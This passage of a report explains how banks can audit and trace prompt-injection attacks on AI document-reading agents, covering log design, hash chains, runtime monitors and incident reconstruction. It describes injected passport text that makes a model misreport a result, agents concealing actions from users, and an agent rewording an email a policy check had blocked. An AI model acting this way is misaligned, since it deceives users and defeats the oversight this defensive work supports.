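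A large general-purpose model may not be the most accurate choice. *HunyuanOCR Technical Report* (2025) reports that a specialised model with about a billion parameters beat much larger general ones, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 768 images of cards, passports, invoices and similar documents. The specialised model's developers built that test, so a bank should repeat the comparison on the kinds of document it receives.

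Small error rates also add up across a document. If a model had a 98 per cent chance of reading each of six passport fields correctly, independently of the others, about 11 per cent of passports would contain at least one mistake. At 95 per cent, the share would be more than a quarter. Errors probably cluster in blurry images, so the true shares may be lower. Check digits would catch most misreadings of the passport number, birth date and expiry date, but none in the name. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) points out that public rankings usually rely on clean, well-aligned scans, so accuracy on a bank's own uploads could fall short of published scores.

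Accuracy scores do not measure resistance to injection, and a model specialised for reading text is not automatically safe. HunyuanOCR's developers, for example, tested their model by prompting it for a set of fields, as one would prompt a general model. A bank that wants the protection Bulatov describes has to ask whether a product follows written instructions at all, because one labelled "text recognition" may still do so.

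Bulatov's rule is easy to apply to passports because the machine-readable zone has a fixed position, a fixed typeface and only 37 permitted characters. The chip is an even better source. The rule would be hard to apply to a proof of address or a company's accounts, which have no standard layout and no check digits. For these documents, a bank could have a model with no tools extract the fields, then have code confirm that each value appears in the text that conventional software recognised on the page. This check would catch a value the model invented but miss a false figure the applicant had printed on the document.

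## What logs have shown and missed

When a false value gets past every check, a bank may learn of it only when someone complains. It then has to work out what happened from whatever its software recorded. In staged tests, researchers have almost always been able to find the faulty step from detailed records, but usually not from logs of tool calls alone.

### What a useful record contains

According to *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), an investigator has to establish what happened, in what context, whether it broke a rule, who was responsible and whether the evidence is trustworthy. For an injected action, the investigator needs the input and its origin, the model's output, the tool call with its exact values, the decision to allow or refuse the call, the result, and the person or account responsible.

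Suppose a bank opens an account in the name of a woman who later says she never applied. A reviewer had approved the application after a comparison model reported that the passport issuer's records matched. The log might look like this:

| Entry | Contents | Written by |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Input | Hash of the passport image, upload session, label "supplied by applicant" | Upload service |
| 2. Model output | Extracted fields and the model's version | Program that called the model |
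| 3. Tool call | Query to the issuer, with name, document number and date of birth | Program that sent the query |
| 4. Permission decision | Allowed: one query per application | Monitor |
| 5. Result | Issuer's reply: "details do not match" | Program that received the reply |
| 6. Model output | Comparison result: "match" | Program that called the model |
| 7. Approval | Reviewer's account, the time, and what the screen showed | Approval service |

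The investigator starts with the approval and works backwards. The reviewer approved because the screen showed a match. The issuer had replied that the details did not match, so the comparison model misreported the reply. The investigator next examines what the model had read, including any text from the passport. An instruction in that input would be a likely cause, but the investigator could not prove it from the log, because models also make such mistakes without an attacker.

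Without entry 5, the log would fit either a wrong reply from the issuer or a wrong report from the model. Nian and colleagues prove more generally that if a rule depends on a field that the log leaves out, no number of other entries can settle whether the software obeyed it.

Logs should also include refused and failed calls. In one example from Nian and colleagues, a policy check blocks an agent's email, the agent rewrites it, and a person approves the second version. If the log contains only the second version, a possible attempt to get around the policy looks like routine work. David C advises logging enough to identify suspicious activity, which may mean the model's full input and output as well as its tool calls. Attackers will probably need several attempts, so failed calls could reveal an attack before it works.

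### The gap in Microsoft 365 Copilot's audit log

Until August 2025, Microsoft 365 Copilot could in some cases access and summarise a file without leaving an entry in the customer's audit log. The security researcher Zack Korman told Microsoft about the flaw. Microsoft reportedly rated it "important", fixed it on 17 August and chose not to notify customers, according to the AI Incident Database's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Allegedly Allowed File Access Without Audit Log Entry*. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* reports that the records now include the SharePoint files Copilot reviewed to answer a user.

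No theft through this gap is on record, but a theft would have been hard to find. If a company searched its older logs for access to a confidential file and found none, someone could still have read the file. Customers who had not heard about the flaw had no reason to suspect this.

The service that grants access should write the log. A file store handles each request before it releases a file, so it can log every one, whatever the model does or reports. Any other service that holds a copy of a file's text, such as a search index, has to log every request too.

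The model is a poor choice to write the log, because an injection that makes it copy a file could also make it leave the copying out of the log. In many successful attacks in Gray Swan's competition, the agent hid its action from the user. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) recommends that the code around the model write every record and keep it in a store that the agent cannot change.

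### Whose name is in the log

A database normally records which account made a request. In an attack like TrendAI's, that would be the agent's account. The log would show the bank's agent reading customer records, as its permissions allowed, but nothing about the applicant whose passport caused it to do so. In the six agencies' example of a hijacked purchasing agent, the logs also look normal.

The bank's software has to attach the application number to everything the agent does in order to connect the request to the applicant. The log entry would then show that the passport agent read a record while working on application 4471. If the record belonged to another customer, the entry would immediately look suspicious.

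The chain can be longer when agents delegate work. Nian and colleagues describe one agent passing a task to a second, which uses a third-party add-on to fetch sensitive data. A log of the last request records the second agent but not the one that started the task.

A log that names the wrong agent can do more harm than one that names none, because it points investigators at the wrong component. *Can the Audit Trail Be Trusted?* (Alzahrani and Alaskar, 2026) reports a scripted test, without a language model, in which an audit log named the wrong agent for all 100 forged messages. Once the log took identities from the agents' credentials, it named the right agent for all 100.

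Even an accurate log can link an action only to an account. The applicant may have used a stolen identity, or may have uploaded a document without knowing that someone else had put an instruction in it. If the harmful agent belongs to an outsider, the victim may not be able to identify its operator. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) proposes a way for authorised investigators and the company that hosts the model to trace such an agent to a user account.

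### A hash chain with three entries

A log is weak evidence if the person under investigation could have edited it. In a hash chain, each entry includes a hash calculated from its own contents and the previous entry's hash:

h(i) = H(h(i−1), record i)

Real systems use a function such as SHA-256, which is too long to work by hand. For illustration, let H multiply the previous hash by 31, add a number that stands for the record, divide by 97 and keep the remainder. The chain starts from 0. Three records, for the query to the issuer, the reply "no match" and the approval, have the numbers 42, 17 and 65:

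- h(1) = remainder of (31 × 0 + 42) ÷ 97 = 42
- h(2) = remainder of (31 × 42 + 17) ÷ 97 = 58
- h(3) = remainder of (31 × 58 + 65) ÷ 97 = 20

Now suppose that someone changes the reply to "match", which has the number 18, or that the software never recorded the reply in the first place:

| Hash after | Original log | Reply altered later | Reply never recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query | 42 | 42 | 42 |
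| Reply | 58 | 59 | No entry |
| Approval | 20 | 51 | 9 |

If the culprit changes only the reply, it no longer matches the stored hash of 58. A culprit who controls the whole log can also recalculate the later hashes, which makes the altered log consistent and gives it a final hash of 51. An investigator can then detect the change only if someone outside the culprit's control has kept the original final hash of 20.

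An outside copy of the log's final hash does not help when the software never recorded the reply. The final hash was 9 from the beginning, so the outside copy is also 9 and the chain passes every test.

Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, built a log for agents on this principle. In tests on synthetic data, it detected every edit, deletion and reordering, with no false alarms. It added about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event. For organisations that do not trust each other, it can publish its hashes on a public blockchain for about $2.30 per 100,000 events. The researchers think storage that nobody can overwrite is enough for internal audits. They do not guarantee that every event reaches the log, or that new entries are true once an attacker controls the computer that writes them.

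Finding a missing entry requires comparing the log with something outside it. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) proposes comparing the data before and after an agent's run. Every change must match a log entry for an approved action, and vice versa. This would expose a customer record that changed without an entry, but it would not have exposed the Copilot gap, because reading a file doesn't change any data.

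### Recovery from a harmful change

Most databases also keep a transaction log, a record of every change in order, so that they can recover after a crash. If a hijacked agent has altered 300 customer records, an administrator can restore a backup and replay the log up to just before the first bad change. If the log contains the old values, the administrator may be able to reverse only the agent's changes and keep the legitimate updates other people have made since. To pick out the agent's changes, the bank needs an audit log that links each one to the agent's run.

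A transaction log usually does not record reads, so it cannot show whose passport details an agent copied. Restoring the database does not undo the leak of a document or reverse a completed payment.

The agent may need restoring as well. Shah and Kathrotia cite tests in which the server running a model kept working data from an abandoned step. The leftover data changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 cases, even though the abandoned text was no longer in the model's input. Rebuilding the working data fixed every case.

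### Detecting attacks from recorded runs

*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) checked saved AgentDojo runs against five general rules, one of which requires approval before any payment. With GPT-4o as the agent, the rules flagged 70.1 per cent of successful attacks, but also 29.3 per cent of 123 harmless runs. In the banking setting, they flagged 97.4 per cent of successful attacks and 79.2 per cent of harmless runs.

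The recordings contained no approvals, so the rules treated every payment as unapproved. Rules that could use more context, such as where a payee came from, were better at separating attacks from legitimate work.

Even at the overall rates, false alarms would overwhelm a bank's reviewers. If 10 of the bank's 10,000 daily runs were attacks, the rules would flag about 7 of them along with 2,900 harmless runs. A rule flagged something before the final harmful call in only 52.4 per cent of the successful attacks. In those cases, there was still time to prevent the call without holding it for approval.

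### Reconstructing what happened

Reconstruction starts after someone has noticed a problem. Shah and Kathrotia staged 240 runs, half of them with a fault such as an injected instruction or the reuse of an old approval. From a log of tool calls alone, their software identified the step that caused the fault in 16.7 per cent of the faulty runs. With full records, the rate was 98.3 per cent, but it fell to 48.3 per cent when they removed the fields that link each piece of content to its source.

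The same people designed the records and chose the faults, so the 98.3 per cent result shows that the records suffice for faults their designers foresaw. Results on logs from other people's systems have been much worse. On Who&When, a 2025 benchmark of failures in teams of agents, the best of three methods found the step that caused the failure only 14.2 per cent of the time.

A newer tool did well on injections specifically. *AgentTracer* (Yao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested it on logs of successful injections mixed with 9,000 ordinary tool calls. Starting from one suspicious call, the tool identified the injection's entry point with 94.17 per cent accuracy and reconstructed the attacker's chain of actions with 93.56 per cent precision. It needs unaltered logs that include the model's written reasoning, and someone has to find the suspicious call first.

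Many applications log too little to trace an incident to its source. *Backtracking Agent Applications Security Incidents* (Cai, Kim and Liu, 2026) describes a research agent that gave a wrong answer. Its log was enough to narrow the cause to a poisoned document in its knowledge base, but not to show which function call had loaded the document, leaving 1,518 candidates in the source code. Developers often leave such calls out of logs to save computing resources, to protect privacy, or because they did not foresee that anyone would need them. The paper's tool, Origin, identified the right call in each of eight test incidents.

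Investigators may also ask a language model to read the log, which introduces new errors. Yun, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings*, used 64 cases from AgentDojo's simulated bank, where agents cited their sources with short labels such as "in-3". In 28 cases, identifying the source required a table that linked labels to records. Without the table, Claude Sonnet 4.6 still named a source in 26 of the 28. It guessed correctly in 22, but a bank could not defend a guess to a customer or a court. With the table, the record supported 24 of its 28 answers.

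An ordinary program that looked up the labels gave the justified answer in all 64 cases, including "cannot tell" when the table was missing. Code is therefore better than a model at following recorded links, and it can check a model's account of them.

### Logging duties under the EU AI Act

Alzahrani and Alaskar note that the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to log events automatically for as long as they are in use, so that others can trace how they worked. This requirement does not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules for high-risk systems, partly because technical standards were late. The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I.

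Systems already in use on the relevant date are generally exempt until their design changes significantly. A bank that installed a high-risk system in November 2027 could therefore run it for years without these duties. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

Many identity checks may fall outside the rules. The Act divides high-risk biometric systems into remote biometric identification, biometric categorisation and emotion recognition. Comparing an applicant's face with their passport does not fit any of these. But an assistant that also made other decisions about the applicant, such as whether to lend to them, could still be high-risk under a different heading.

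### Identity documents in logs

If a bank logged each model's full input, the log could hold a second copy of every passport. Attackers could steal customers' identity documents from the log, and investigators would need access to it.

The bank can avoid the second copy by logging a hash of the image and a pointer to the applicant's file. A plain hash is not enough to protect short identifiers. A nine-digit passport number has only a billion possible values, so a thief could hash each one until it matched. Shah and Kathrotia recommend keyed hashes, which a thief can't check guesses against without the secret key.

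An investigator can't read a page from its hash, so the bank still has to keep the original somewhere. Shah and Kathrotia suggest cropping images or blacking out personal details before the images are stored. That protects the applicant, but cropping a passport to its standard fields could remove the text that misled the model.

Bindschaedler and colleagues instead encrypt each event's contents with a separate key and store them apart from the hash chain. The chain contains only hashes of the contents, so the bank could later delete a passport without breaking the chain. An auditor who needs three events out of a thousand receives three keys. But if a court compelled the bank to hand over the key for a whole batch, every event in the batch would become readable.

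Their system also leaves out the model's written reasoning, partly for privacy, although AgentTracer depends on that reasoning. A bank that leaves it out too loses some ability to trace an injection.

How long to keep the contents depends partly on whether the agent has a memory. Cai and colleagues note that an attacker can poison an agent's memory in one run and cause harm in a later one, so a bank that deleted its logs after 30 days might lose the evidence of how the attack began. Shah and Kathrotia advise keeping source material for as long as the agent keeps any memory built from it. An agent that checks passports and carries nothing over from one applicant to the next does not have this problem, so the bank could base the period on how long customers typically take to dispute an account.
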